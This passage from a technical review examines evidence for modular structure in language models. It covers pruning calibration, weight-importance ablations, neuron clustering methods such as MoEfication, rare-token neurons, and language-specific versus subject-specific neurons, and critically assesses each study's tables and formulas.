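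### Pruning with related text

The second experiment changed the calibration set. If different material needs different weights, a model pruned using MMLU questions should do better on MMLU than one pruned using SIQA questions, and worse on SIQA. The published results were as follows.

| Model and test | Calibrated on C4 | Calibrated on MMLU | Calibrated on SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B on MMLU | 33.98% | 35.16% | 34.77% |
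| Llama-2-13B on MMLU | 43.75% | 44.92% | 40.23% |
| Llama-3-8B on MMLU | 30.08% | 34.77% | 29.30% |
| Llama-2-7B on SIQA | 43.36% | 42.19% | 41.02% |
| Llama-2-13B on SIQA | 57.03% | 54.30% | 55.08% |
| Llama-3-8B on SIQA | 50.39% | 56.64% | 56.64% |

Calibration with MMLU gave the best MMLU scores for every model, although for Llama-2-7B its lead over SIQA was probably one question. The prediction failed on SIQA, where calibration with SIQA was the worst choice for Llama-2-7B, did worse than C4 for Llama-2-13B, and only tied with MMLU for Llama-3-8B.

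In models other than Llama-2-7B, calibration with SIQA beat calibration with MMLU in three of six comparisons on SIQA, PIQA and HellaSwag, by at most 1.17 percentage points, and tied in the other three. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that it always did better. They attribute its failure in Llama-2-7B to a loss of general language ability, since calibration with SIQA also gave the worst perplexity.

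In the preprint, which compared SIQA with BoolQ, the result for Llama-2-7B was the opposite. Calibrating with SIQA gave the best score on SIQA, 46.48%, compared with 42.97% when calibrating with BoolQ and 41.41% with C4. For Llama-7B, calibrating with SIQA gave 34.38%, below the 39.84% with BoolQ. The result is weak support for the theory because it changes direction between models and between versions of the pruning rule.

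The calibration set affected which weights Wanda removed in every layer, so even a clear success would not have shown that the specialised weights are in the deep layers. One could test that by varying the calibration set only in the deep layers and keeping the shallow layers the same.

### Other evidence on where specialised weights are

Several later studies used other methods to look for task-specific processing, and their results agree only partly. *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) found it concentrated in the deep layers of Qwen3 models of several sizes and of Nemotron-12B, which has a different architecture. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) examined how fine-tuning changes the weights of Gemma-2-9B. The changes most specific to a target task, and least like those from general instruction training, were mostly after layer 20, especially between layers 26 and 30.

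*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) found a much weaker trend. In Qwen2.5 models, the activation differences associated with abilities such as mathematics were spread over all layers and only mildly concentrated in later ones. A few of the differences were very large.

In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found no clear trend with depth. They used Wanda's scores to select the most important weights in each layer for school mathematics, then discarded those that were also among the most important for a non-mathematical task. The remaining weights were spread roughly evenly over the layers of Llama-3.2-1B. They had selected the same share of weights in every layer, so if deep layers were more specialised, more of the weights selected there should have remained. However, Wanda's score depends partly on a weight's size, which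 is the same for both tasks, so Wanda may select the same weights for both even where the tasks depend on different ones.

*Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) found that larger models generally shared a smaller proportion of their important weights between tasks. The pairs of tasks that overlapped most in one model tended to overlap most in others too. But the overlap was only weakly related to how much a model forgot one task when it learned another. So two tasks with few important weights in common can still interfere with each other, which is a reason not to treat low overlap as proof of separate modules.

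### What happens when high-scoring weights are removed

Wang and colleagues measured how selective weights are for each subject, but they did not remove the highest-scoring weights for one subject to see whether the model lost that subject and kept the others. Their findings therefore don't show whether those weights are necessary for the subject or could work alone. Other researchers have removed weights chosen by the same product of weight and gradient, or by a similar score, and their results are a better guide to what such scores mean.

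Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2 models further on six languages and added up each weight's scores, computed with the loss in place of D. They then set the highest-scoring 3% of weights in each matrix to zero. In Llama-2-7B, this raised perplexity on Arabic from 6.77 to more than 127,000, and to above 40,000 in all 11 languages in their main comparison. Removing a random 3% raised perplexity on Arabic only to 7.90, and removing the lowest-scoring 3% left it at 6.77. The score therefore separates important groups of weights from unimportant ones very well, despite its errors for single weights.

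But the high-scoring weights were important for every language. Some of them belong to the dimensions with massive activations, but Zhang's team found that the others mattered too. Removing weights the team selected using Russian, however, mainly harmed Russian and the closely related Ukrainian.

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion with six models from three families. Removing the top 1% of the weights important in English, Chinese and French raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Removing weights important for just one language did far less general damage.

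Cui's team measured the specific effects by using the models' hidden states to predict brain scans of people listening to *The Little Prince*. Removing the weights for a language worsened the predictions most for speakers of that language. The effects of the English and French weights overlapped more with each other than with the effects of the Chinese weights. These results are evidence for a large shared core with smaller specialised parts, although predicting brain scans is an indirect test of what a model can do in a language.

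Removing very few weights may be enough to ruin a model's performance on a single task. Datta and colleagues set about 1,500 of Llama-3.2-3B's weights (0.5 per million) to zero, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on most of their tests. Removing the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone had a much smaller effect. With 8,000 weights removed, Qwen3-4B answered a mathematics problem about a boy called Greg by repeating his name. Datta's team chose the weights separately for each task but did not report whether removing one task's weights also lowered accuracy on the others, so the model may need these weights for almost everything.

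Christ's team did make that comparison, and their results are the strongest evidence here for separable weights. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, removing the weights with the highest Wanda scores for mathematics destroyed performance on mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. When the team kept the weights that also mattered for the non-mathematical task and removed only the rest of this group, the models still lost their mathematical ability, but the other two abilities declined only about as much as after removing random weights.

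This may somewhat overstate how separate the mathematical weights are, because the team tried eight shares of weights and reported the best one for each comparison. As with the super experts, the same damage could also lower scores more in mathematics than on tests that only require choosing an answer. However, multiplying the selected weights by a small factor (1.1 in the smaller models and 1.01 in the largest) raised scores on school mathematics by 4–17% and left the other abilities almost unchanged, and greater sensitivity to damage cannot easily explain that improvement.

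## Sorting a trained model's neurons into groups

Researchers can also sort neurons into groups by their weights or activity, then test whether each group has its own function. The studies of single weights started from a subject instead and looked for the weights that mattered for it. A sorting algorithm produces groups even from random numbers, so the groups are evidence of modules only if they do better than random groups of the same size and if removing one harms a particular function much more than others. Neurons with related functions appear in the same group more often than chance would predict, but there is much less evidence that removing a group has such a selective effect.

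### Dividing a layer without changing its output

Zhang, Lin and colleagues developed an influential method in *MoEfication* (2021), after finding that few of T5's neurons were active on any one input. It works because the order of the neurons in a feed-forward layer is arbitrary. Let P be a matrix that puts the entries of a vector in a new order. Its transpose Pᵀ restores the old order, and f acts on each entry separately, so

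W₂ f(W₁x) = W₂PᵀP f(W₁x) = (W₂Pᵀ) f((PW₁)x)

Reordering the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way therefore leaves the output unchanged. One can then cut the layer into groups of neighbouring neurons and add up their outputs:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ W₂⁽ⁱ⁾ f(W₁⁽ⁱ⁾x)

Running every group gives exactly the original output. Skipping a group does not change the output if all its neurons output zero, so it helps to put neurons that are active together in the same group.

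Zhang's team tried two ways of doing this. One was to cluster neurons with similar incoming weights, which should respond to similar hidden states. The other was to link every pair of neurons n and m with the strength

Σₓ hₙ(x) hₘ(x)

where hₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and the sum covers the inputs on which both are active. An algorithm then divided the neurons into equal groups with strong links inside each. The groups had 32 neurons, so a layer of 4,096 neurons had 128 groups. For each token, a small extra network predicted which groups would be most active, and the model ran only those. Running a quarter of the neurons halved the model's total computation.

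### How well random groups do

The table shows the accuracy of the 700-million-parameter T5 model when it ran only 20% of its feed-forward neurons. The tests cover film review sentiment, whether one sentence follows from another, and reading comprehension. The "one neuron" rows show results when the groups to run were selected using the incoming weights of one randomly chosen neuron from each group.

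| Groups | Basis for choosing which to run | Sentiment | Inference | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | Runs everything | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| Random | Actual activity | 95.9% | 87.3% | 80.0% |
| Similar weights | Actual activity | 95.5% | 88.8% | 80.9% |
| Joint activity | Actual activity | 96.3% | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| Random | Predicted activity | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Similar weights | Predicted activity | 95.9% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
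| Joint activity | Predicted activity | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Random | One neuron | 65.9% | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Similar weights | One neuron | 70.6% | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| Joint activity | One neuron | 85.3% | 68.5% | 54.7% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues concluded from their results that T5 had learned functional partitions. Good accuracy with a fifth of the neurons is weak evidence for this, because random groups also kept most of the accuracy when the groups to use were chosen well. Activation sparsity probably explains why. A fifth of 128 groups is about 26, and however the neurons are grouped, some set of 26 groups contains the 26 most active neurons.

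The differences between random and sorted groups are more informative, especially in the "one neuron" rows. There, reading accuracy was 54.7% with groups based on joint activity, but close to the 25% expected from guessing with random groups, where one neuron's activity is little help in predicting that of the other 31. So certain neurons in T5 tend to be active together, which the sparsity counts alone could not show.

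The model used some groups much more often than others. In the smallest T5, some groups ran on more than 80% of the film reviews and others on fewer than 10%. Inputs that used a rarely used group resembled one another, while those that used a common group were no more alike than inputs in general. Zhang's team interpreted the rarely used groups as specialised. But all the inputs were film reviews, so any specialisation was in kinds of review, which are much narrower than subjects.

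### Scoring the functions of neurons

Two years later, *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such groups had functions. It defined 576 narrow functions, each of which was to tell two kinds of text apart. Of these, 529 distinguished senses of a word, 39 distinguished true from false facts of a particular type, and 8 came from standard language tasks.

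Each neuron's score for each function was its average precision. This calculation ranks the texts by the neuron's highest activation on any token. For each text of the target kind, it finds the share of texts of that kind in the ranking down to and including that one. The score is the average of these shares. Suppose three of four texts use "bank" to mean a riverbank. If they rank first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92. If they rank second, third and fourth, it is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3, or 0.64. A high score shows that the neuron responds selectively to the target kind of text, but the model may not use that information.

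For each function, Zhang and Zeng's team called the top-scoring 1% of neurons in a layer specialised. They divided each layer of T5 into 16 groups with the MoEfication method and counted the specialised neurons in each group. They called a group functional if spreading the specialised neurons evenly at random would put that many in the group less than once in a thousand times. The table shows the share of groups that were functional.

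| Model and groups | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained, sorted groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

A quarter of the random groups in the trained model passed the test for word senses, because the test treats the 529 functions as independent. If one neuron is specialised for a hundred pairs of word senses, whichever group receives it gains a hundred points. Without the comparison with random groups, the 33.8% result would look like strong evidence of modules for word senses, but most of it comes from this flaw in the test. The results for facts and tasks are much more reliable.

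Even in the functional groups, the concentration was moderate. With 16 groups, an even spread would put about 6% of a function's specialised neurons in each. The functional groups for tasks had 3.3 times as many on average, or roughly a fifth, so most of the specialised neurons were elsewhere. (The average seems to count layers with no functional group as zero, so the concentration may be higher in the layers that have one.)

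### Disturbing 3% of the groups

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested whether the groups mattered by adding random noise to the neurons' activations. For this experiment, they divided each layer into 96 groups and ranked the groups by their scores on four tasks. They added noise only in the last four layers, where neurons scored best on tasks. Adding it to a tenth of the groups in those layers, about 3% of all the groups in the model, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, close to the level of guessing.

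They then disturbed the same number of scattered neurons, chosen for their high individual scores. Disturbing whole groups did more damage, but only when they disturbed more than 6% of the neurons. Zhang and Zeng's team infer that the neurons in a group cooperate, so that a high-scoring neuron can do little without its group. Alternatively, the top groups may have included neurons that are active on nearly every input, like the common groups in *MoEfication*. Noise in those neurons would damage any task, whether or not they cooperate.

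Accuracy also fell on five tasks that the team had not used to choose the groups, so the results do not show selective damage. They suggest that the groups matter for language tasks in general. Showing that the groups form a module would also require an ability that survived the damage, such as distinguishing word senses. A related test found a much smaller effect in Switch Transformer, a model built with experts from the start. After further training, the model scored 74.45% using only a task's functional experts and 72.78% using only other experts.

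### When the groups settle

Zhang and Zeng's team also trained a T5 model from scratch to see when its groups acquired their functions. They applied the finished model's groups to versions saved earlier in training, ranked the groups by their scores on each function, and measured the correlation between rankings in successive versions. It reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, while the rankings of single neurons took until about 75% to settle. The team concluded that the model first learns a coarse modular structure and then the functions of individual neurons.

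Part of this difference is expected, because a group's score averages over many neurons and so fluctuates less. But random groups' scores are averages too, and they settled more slowly than those of the sorted groups, which makes the early grouping more convincing. However, the correlation between successive versions measures only how fast the rankings were changing, and many small changes could still have added up to a large one.

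### Groups that serve every task

Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, used groups of this kind to improve later training. They clustered neurons by their incoming weights, usually into 64 groups, and ran the 16 or 32 groups with the highest scores. A group's score was the dot product of the hidden state x with the average of its neurons' incoming weights wⱼ. Since

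x · average(wⱼ) = average(x · wⱼ)

this is the same as the average input its neurons receive, and no extra network is needed to predict it.

In one comparison of eight language tasks, some groups were active in all of them. Group 33 was often active in every task, while group 19 was very active in two, QQP and MNLI, and hardly active in two others, MRPC and RTE. Group 19 does not look like a module for a particular skill, because its activity differs between tasks that require the same skill. QQP and MRPC both involve judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and MNLI and RTE both involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. The group may instead respond to the style of the text, since MRPC and RTE draw largely on news.

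Training with only some groups running raised average accuracy on the eight tasks from 84.35% to 85.09% for BERT-Large, an early language model from Google, and from 84.61% to 85.45% for the largest GPT-2. Qiu and colleagues found that BERT-Large kept this gain when they ran all the groups after training. Dividing the layers of a normally trained model gave no gain on average. The groups therefore seem to help the model learn, and the finished model does not need to run as separate parts.

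### Function modules in Qwen2.5

The studies described above either chose the functions first or sorted the neurons one layer at a time. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted all of a model's feed-forward neurons at once, together with the texts that activate them. They used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 8,400 prompts divided equally among coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They did not give the sorting algorithm these subject labels.

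For each neuron and prompt, they averaged the size of the neuron's activation over all tokens. They then standardised the results, so that a positive value means the neuron is more active than usual for that neuron. The algorithm puts every neuron and every prompt in exactly one of K modules and tries to maximise

L = ξ × B, where B = K / Σₖ (1 / (nₖmₖ))

Here ξ is the average activation of neurons on the prompts in their own module, and nₖ and mₖ are the numbers of neurons and prompts in module k. The factor B is small if any module is tiny. Without it, the algorithm could raise ξ by making one huge module and many trivial ones. Starting from an ordinary clustering, the algorithm moves each neuron to whichever module gives the highest L, does the same for each prompt, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

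We can try this on the earlier example of four neurons, two pieces of code and two recipes. Standardisation turns each 1 into +1 and each 0 into −1. In the grouped model, the algorithm would put A and B with the code and C and D with the recipes, so ξ is 1. We built the scattered model without these groups, but the algorithm must still return two modules. One of the best splits puts A and B with Code 1 and Recipe 1, and C and D with the other two texts. The average activation is 0.5 within these modules and −0.5 between them, so a plot of the averages would still show two clear blocks.

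Yu and colleagues present a plot of this kind for ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model as clear evidence of separate modules. With thousands of prompts, chance would produce much fainter blocks than in our example, but only a comparison with randomised data would show how faint. The team compared their method only with other clustering algorithms, and it achieved the highest L every time, as expected, because it maximises L. The modules are also "decoupled" partly by definition, since the method assigns each neuron to at most one module.

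A better test used 1,400 prompts that the team had kept out of the sorting. They trained a simple classifier to predict a prompt's category from the average activity of each module. With ten modules in the largest model, the classifier was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 61.4–73.4% for modules from other clustering methods and 14.3% for random guessing. The modules are therefore selective on new text. But code and translation requests look little like ethical questions, so the classifier may be detecting vocabulary or format.

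To name the modules, the team gave another language model the prompts that activated each one most. In Qwen2.5-3B, they labelled one module "Information Retrieval" and found most of its neurons in the early layers, while those for mathematics and code were deeper. They concluded that retrieving information requires only the early layers. However, the description that seems to match this module is about short, direct queries, often only a line long, so the module may respond to prompt length rather than to information retrieval.

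The unusual activations at the first token could produce such a module. Suppose a neuron has the value 100 at the first token and 1 at every other token. Its average would be about 6 on a 20-token prompt but 1.2 on a 500-token prompt, so it would look specialised for short queries. The early-layer neurons that create massive activations behave somewhat like this. Yu's team did not report whether the module depended on the first token.

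They also did not ablate any of the modules, so we do not know whether the model needs the programming module to write programs, or whether removing it would affect mathematics and translation.

### Neurons for rare tokens

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, looked for a module for rare words and concluded that there wasn't one. They examined the last feed-forward layer of two GPT-2 models and three Pythia models. They mean-ablated one neuron at a time and measured the average absolute change in the model's loss on rare tokens. They defined rare tokens as the least frequent 15%, after excluding extremely rare ones that behaved erratically.

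They then ranked the neurons by their effect. For most of the influential neurons, the effect declined with rank according to a power law:

log(effect) ≈ −κ log(rank) + β

The top 1% or so of neurons had larger effects than this line predicts, and Liu's team call them rare-token neurons. The ranking on common tokens had no such group. The team did not remove all the rare-token neurons together and compare the effect on rare and common tokens, so it is unclear how selective they are as a group.

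The activity of the rare-token neurons was somewhat coordinated. The team counted how many independent patterns accounted for 95% of the variation in a set of neurons, then divided by the number of neurons, so a lower result means more coordination. The result was 0.72–0.81 for rare-token neurons and 0.82–0.90 for random ones. The model had no special route to the rare-token neurons through attention. Removing one influential attention head changed their activity no more than removing a random head did, while removing all the heads in a layer reduced it by 45–50%.

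To test for modules, they linked the rare-token neurons by how much information one neuron's activity gives about another's, then calculated the Q-score of the best grouping.

| Model | Rare-token neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.27 | 0.18 |

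The rare-token neurons scored higher than random ones in all five models, but only the difference in Pythia-2.8B was statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues call the pattern inconsistent. If there were no real difference, higher scores in all five models would occur about 3% of the time if the models were independent, and somewhat more often because models from the same family are not. The results do not support the conclusion that rare-token neurons are no more clustered than random ones.

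Another problem is that the Q-score measures whether the rare-token neurons split into smaller groups, not whether they form a module together. If they formed one tight module with equally strong links between all neurons, the best possible Q would be zero. Testing for a module would require comparing the links among these neurons with their links to the rest of the layer. The lower number of independent patterns is closer to such a test, and it modestly supports the idea that they work as a group.

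### Selective damage, and modules that sorting can miss

Of these studies, *MoEfication* and *Emergent Modularity* compared their groups with random groups, and Liu's team compared rare-token neurons with random neurons. None of them showed that removing a group damages one function and spares others. Evidence for this comes mainly from Han and colleagues, whose ablations did far more damage within a domain than outside it. However, they clustered tasks rather than neurons, based on how many of their most important neurons the tasks shared.

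The resulting clusters closely matched the four domains (language and three kinds of reasoning), with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, the same method separated only language from everything else. Shared vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain all of the separation, because GPT-2 received the same words. But even two tasks in the same domain shared on average only 12.9% of their combined top neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

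Sorting can also miss separate mechanisms that share neurons, as in superposition, but an experimenter may still be able to remove one mechanism without damaging the other. Suppose one neuron's value is a + b and another's is a − b, where one task needs a and a second task needs b. Removing either neuron damages both tasks. But half the sum of the two values is a, so an experimenter can remove a and leave b intact by setting that combination to zero.

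In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for a double dissociation in small recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. In a double dissociation, removing one part harms only task A and removing another harms only task B. The two tasks were responding in the direction opposite to a signal and reporting which of two signals was stronger. In networks whose activation function was tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, their index of double dissociation was 0.00 when they assigned neurons to tasks by activity. Searching for a better assignment raised it only to 0.08. Removing combinations of neurons raised it to 0.37 when the combinations had to be at right angles to one another, and to 0.47 when they did not. In networks with a smooth version of ReLU, sorting single neurons gave an index of 0.59.

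Saha and colleagues also report separate combinations for grammar and meaning in language models, but they did not remove any of them in that work. They checked whether sentences with similar meanings were close together in one set of combinations and sentences with similar grammar were close together in the other. This shows that the two kinds of information are separable in the hidden states. It does not show whether a language model could still process meaning after losing its ability to process grammar.

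## Neurons for languages but not for school subjects

The best candidates for removable modules in ordinary language models are groups of neurons that respond mainly to one language. Several teams have found neurons that are active mostly on French, Chinese or computer code, and removing the neurons for one language can make a model much worse at it while hardly affecting the others. A 2026 study looked for similar neurons for school subjects, such as biology and history, and concluded that they do not exist. The evidence for language neurons is fairly strong, although it depends on how one measures the damage from removing them. The evidence against subject neurons is weaker, because the study's method could easily have missed them.

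### Finding neurons by the languages that activate them

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a measure called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They ran Llama 2 and several other models on Wikipedia articles in up to seven languages: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. They counted a neuron as active on a token if its value after the activation function (the gate value, in Llama) was above zero. If pₖ is the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron is active, then

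p′ₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

LAPE is low if one or two languages account for most of a neuron's activity. A neuron that is equally active in all seven languages has a LAPE of log 7, or 1.95. One that is active on 60% of Japanese tokens and 2% of the tokens in each other language has a LAPE of 0.75. Tang's team selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE, leaving out those that were rarely active in any of the seven languages.

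In Llama-2-70B, this identified about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons. Each language had roughly 5,000 to 6,000, except English, which had 836. The second layer contained about 7,000. Layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and the last layers convert it back into words.

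Setting one language's neurons to zero raised perplexity mainly in that language. The model also answered questions, and GPT-4 graded its answers from 1 to 10. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the average grade in Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while removing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The effects were less separate for related languages. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the grade in French from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as much as removing the French neurons, which lowered it to 2.50. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, probably because the two languages have many characters in common.

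The neurons also affect which language the model writes in. Llama-2-70B answered 40% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian. When Tang's team raised the Indonesian neurons to their average value on Indonesian text, the share rose to 99%. Using such neurons to make a model more capable seems harder. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried and failed to use them to improve performance in languages with little training data.

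### Neurons that prefer a language but may not be necessary for it

A neuron can be active mostly on Vietnamese without the model needing it for Vietnamese. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, made this objection to LAPE and proposed a method that starts from the model's output. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the score of an output and divides it among the neurons, working backwards one layer at a time and keeping the total the same at each layer. A neuron's part of the score is its relevance, R. For each language, they then computed the kurtosis of each neuron's relevance over many texts:

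kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

where μ is the mean of R and σ is its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high if a neuron usually contributes about the same amount but occasionally contributes far more or less. For example, a neuron whose relevance is 1 on half of the texts and −1 on the other half has a kurtosis of 1. One whose relevance is 1 on one text, −1 on another and zero on 98 more has a kurtosis of 50. CRANE selects neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others.

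Le and Li set equal numbers of neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero, choosing them by LAPE, by CRANE or at random. They tested the model on multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Vietnamese, and scored each removal by combining two numbers:

precision = drop in own language / (drop in own language + largest drop in another language)

recall = drop in own language / original accuracy

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

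Removing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons, for instance, lowered accuracy in Vietnamese from 37.2% to 22.3%, a drop of 14.9 points. The largest drop in another language was 10.6 points, in English. Precision is therefore 14.9/(14.9 + 10.6), or 0.58, and recall is 14.9/37.2, or 0.40, which gives a final score of 0.47.

| Language | LAPE | CRANE | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.127 |
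| Chinese | 0.034 | 0.078 | 0.153 |
| Vietnamese | 0.000 | 0.475 | 0.060 |

LAPE did worse than random selection in all three languages, which strongly supports Le and Li's objection, at least for this model and these tests. But the neurons selected by their own method, CRANE, are not very specific either. Random selection beat CRANE for Chinese. Removing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons lowered English accuracy from 45.8% to 35.2%, almost as much as removing its English neurons did (34.8%). Le and Li describe the neurons as selective but not exclusive.

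Le and Li's use of multiple-choice questions does not seem to explain why their results disagree with those of Tang's team. A model can answer such questions with a single letter, so removing neurons that help it write Chinese might have little effect on its score. But Le and Li also graded written answers, and removing the neurons found with LAPE had little effect on those grades either. The same was true of the chat version of the model, whose answers averaged 6.8 to 8.0 out of 10 before the removal. Tang's team graded answers from a model ten times as large, which may explain some of the difference.

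Later results from a newer model are more favourable to LAPE. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) set each language's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to their average values in the other languages. Changing the neurons LAPE identified reduced reading comprehension accuracy by an average of 2.75 percentage points in the neurons' own language and 0.07 in the others. But changing LAPE's English neurons had no measurable effect on the model's predictions of English text. LAPE does not distinguish between different negative gate values, and most of the neurons that distinguish English from other languages have negative values on English text.

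The paper proposes comparing the whole range of a neuron's values instead. For languages j and k, the overlap is

overlap = ∫ min(pⱼ(v), pₖ(v)) dv

where pₖ(v) is how densely the neuron's values in language k are concentrated around v. The overlap is 1 if the neuron behaves identically in both languages and 0 if its values never coincide. Neurons that this method assigned to a single language did more damage than LAPE's, lowering accuracy by 4.94 points in their own language and by nothing on average in the others. It found almost no neurons for Chinese alone. However, removing 232 neurons that it assigned to Chinese and Japanese together harmed both languages. LAPE therefore seems to find some neurons that a language needs, but to miss many others.

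### One method for languages and subjects

In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee used the same method to select neurons for languages and for school subjects. They studied Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which together have 939,008 feed-forward neurons. The languages were English, Spanish, Chinese and code (short Python programs). The subjects were quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

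For each neuron, they averaged the absolute value of its activation over all the text in each domain. If M_d is this average for domain d, the neuron's domain share is

share = M_d / (sum of M over all four domains)

A neuron with mean activities of 6, 2, 1 and 1 in four domains has a share of 6/10, or 0.6, for the first domain. A neuron equally active in all four has a share of 0.25 for each. Armstrong and colleagues treated a share above 0.6 as a strong preference. They excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activity, to leave out the massive activations that models rely on for every kind of text.

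For each domain, they then set the 2% of neurons with the highest shares to zero and tested the model on all four domains. They compared the result with removing a random 2%:

damage = loss with the domain's neurons removed − loss with random neurons removed

The results form a damage matrix, with a row for each group of neurons removed and a column for each domain tested. If each domain has its own module, damage should be high on the diagonal, where the domain tested is the one whose neurons were removed, and close to zero elsewhere.

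That is what they found for languages. The table gives damage in nats.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 0.6 | 1.14% | 0.65% | 0.84% |
| Average damage to own language | 1.82 | 2.19 | 3.37 |
| Average damage to other languages | −0.012 | −0.060 | 0.006 |

Loss is measured in nats. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so an increase of 1 nat means that this probability fell by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Increases of 1.82 and 3.37 nats correspond to factors of about 6 and 29. The damage was greatest for Chinese in Mistral-7B, at 8.58 nats, a factor of more than 5,000. Removing the same neurons raised the loss on English by only 0.013 nats more than removing random ones did.

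One set of random neurons is a weak control, but *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports a similar contrast using three random sets from the same layers, with each neuron shifted by as many standard deviations as the language neurons. Shifting the random neurons raised the loss by 0.013 nats, compared with 1.198 for the language neurons. The selective damage to languages is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the control.

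A model can still understand a language after its loss on that language rises sharply. An increase of 1.198 nats cuts the probability of the right token by a factor of about 3.3, but the same neurons accounted for only 22% of Llama-3.1-8B's margin over guessing on reading comprehension. Many language neurons may help the model choose words in the right language more than they help it understand what it reads. This would fit Armstrong's finding that the Spanish and Chinese neurons are concentrated in the last layers.

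No neuron in any of the three models had a share above 0.6 for any subject. For 99% of the neurons in each model, the highest share for any subject was 0.388 or less. Armstrong's team concluded that the models have no neurons dedicated to these subjects.

### Readable information without dedicated neurons

The models do represent the subject of a question. Armstrong and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, to predict which of the four subject groups a question belonged to. It was right more than 85% of the time.

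A probe can tell which subject a question is about even if no neuron specialises in one. Suppose one neuron has the value 5 on biology questions and 4 on law questions, while another has 4 on biology and 5 on law. Neither has a share above 5/9, or 0.56, and removing either would affect both subjects about equally. But subtracting the second value from the first gives 1 for biology and −1 for law, so a probe could identify the subject every time. A probe can add up thousands of such small differences. So the differences between datasets that Wang and colleagues found in the deep layers of Llama-2-7B need not come from separate groups of neurons.

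The probe's accuracy is less impressive than it may appear. Elementary science made up over 40% of the questions, so a classifier that always chose it would be right over 40% of the time. The elementary science questions also all came from two collections that the other subjects did not use, so the probe could have recognised them by their style rather than their subject.

Even if no single neuron carries a piece of information, suppressing a combination of neurons may remove it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for such combinations using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's output as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Of about two million directions in Llama-3.2-1B, 540 were specific to one language, and suppressing a language's directions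 raised perplexity mainly in that language. Armstrong's team tested only individual neurons, so their result doesn't rule out such directions for school subjects.

### Why the method could miss subject neurons

The domain share averages over all tokens, so it is much better at finding language neurons than subject neurons. Almost every token of a Chinese text is recognisably Chinese, but most words in a biology question are ordinary English. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on biological terms and 0.5 on everything else, and one in 20 tokens in the biomedical questions is a biological term. The neuron's average is 0.975 on those questions and 0.5 on the other three groups, which gives a share of only 0.39, far below the threshold.

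The choice of subjects creates a similar problem. Elementary science includes biology, so a neuron for biology might have mean activities of 5, 5, 1 and 1, and its highest share would be 0.42. The quantitative group combines algebra, physics and formal logic, which lowers the mean activity of any neuron that responds to only one of them. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that narrower subjects might give a different result.

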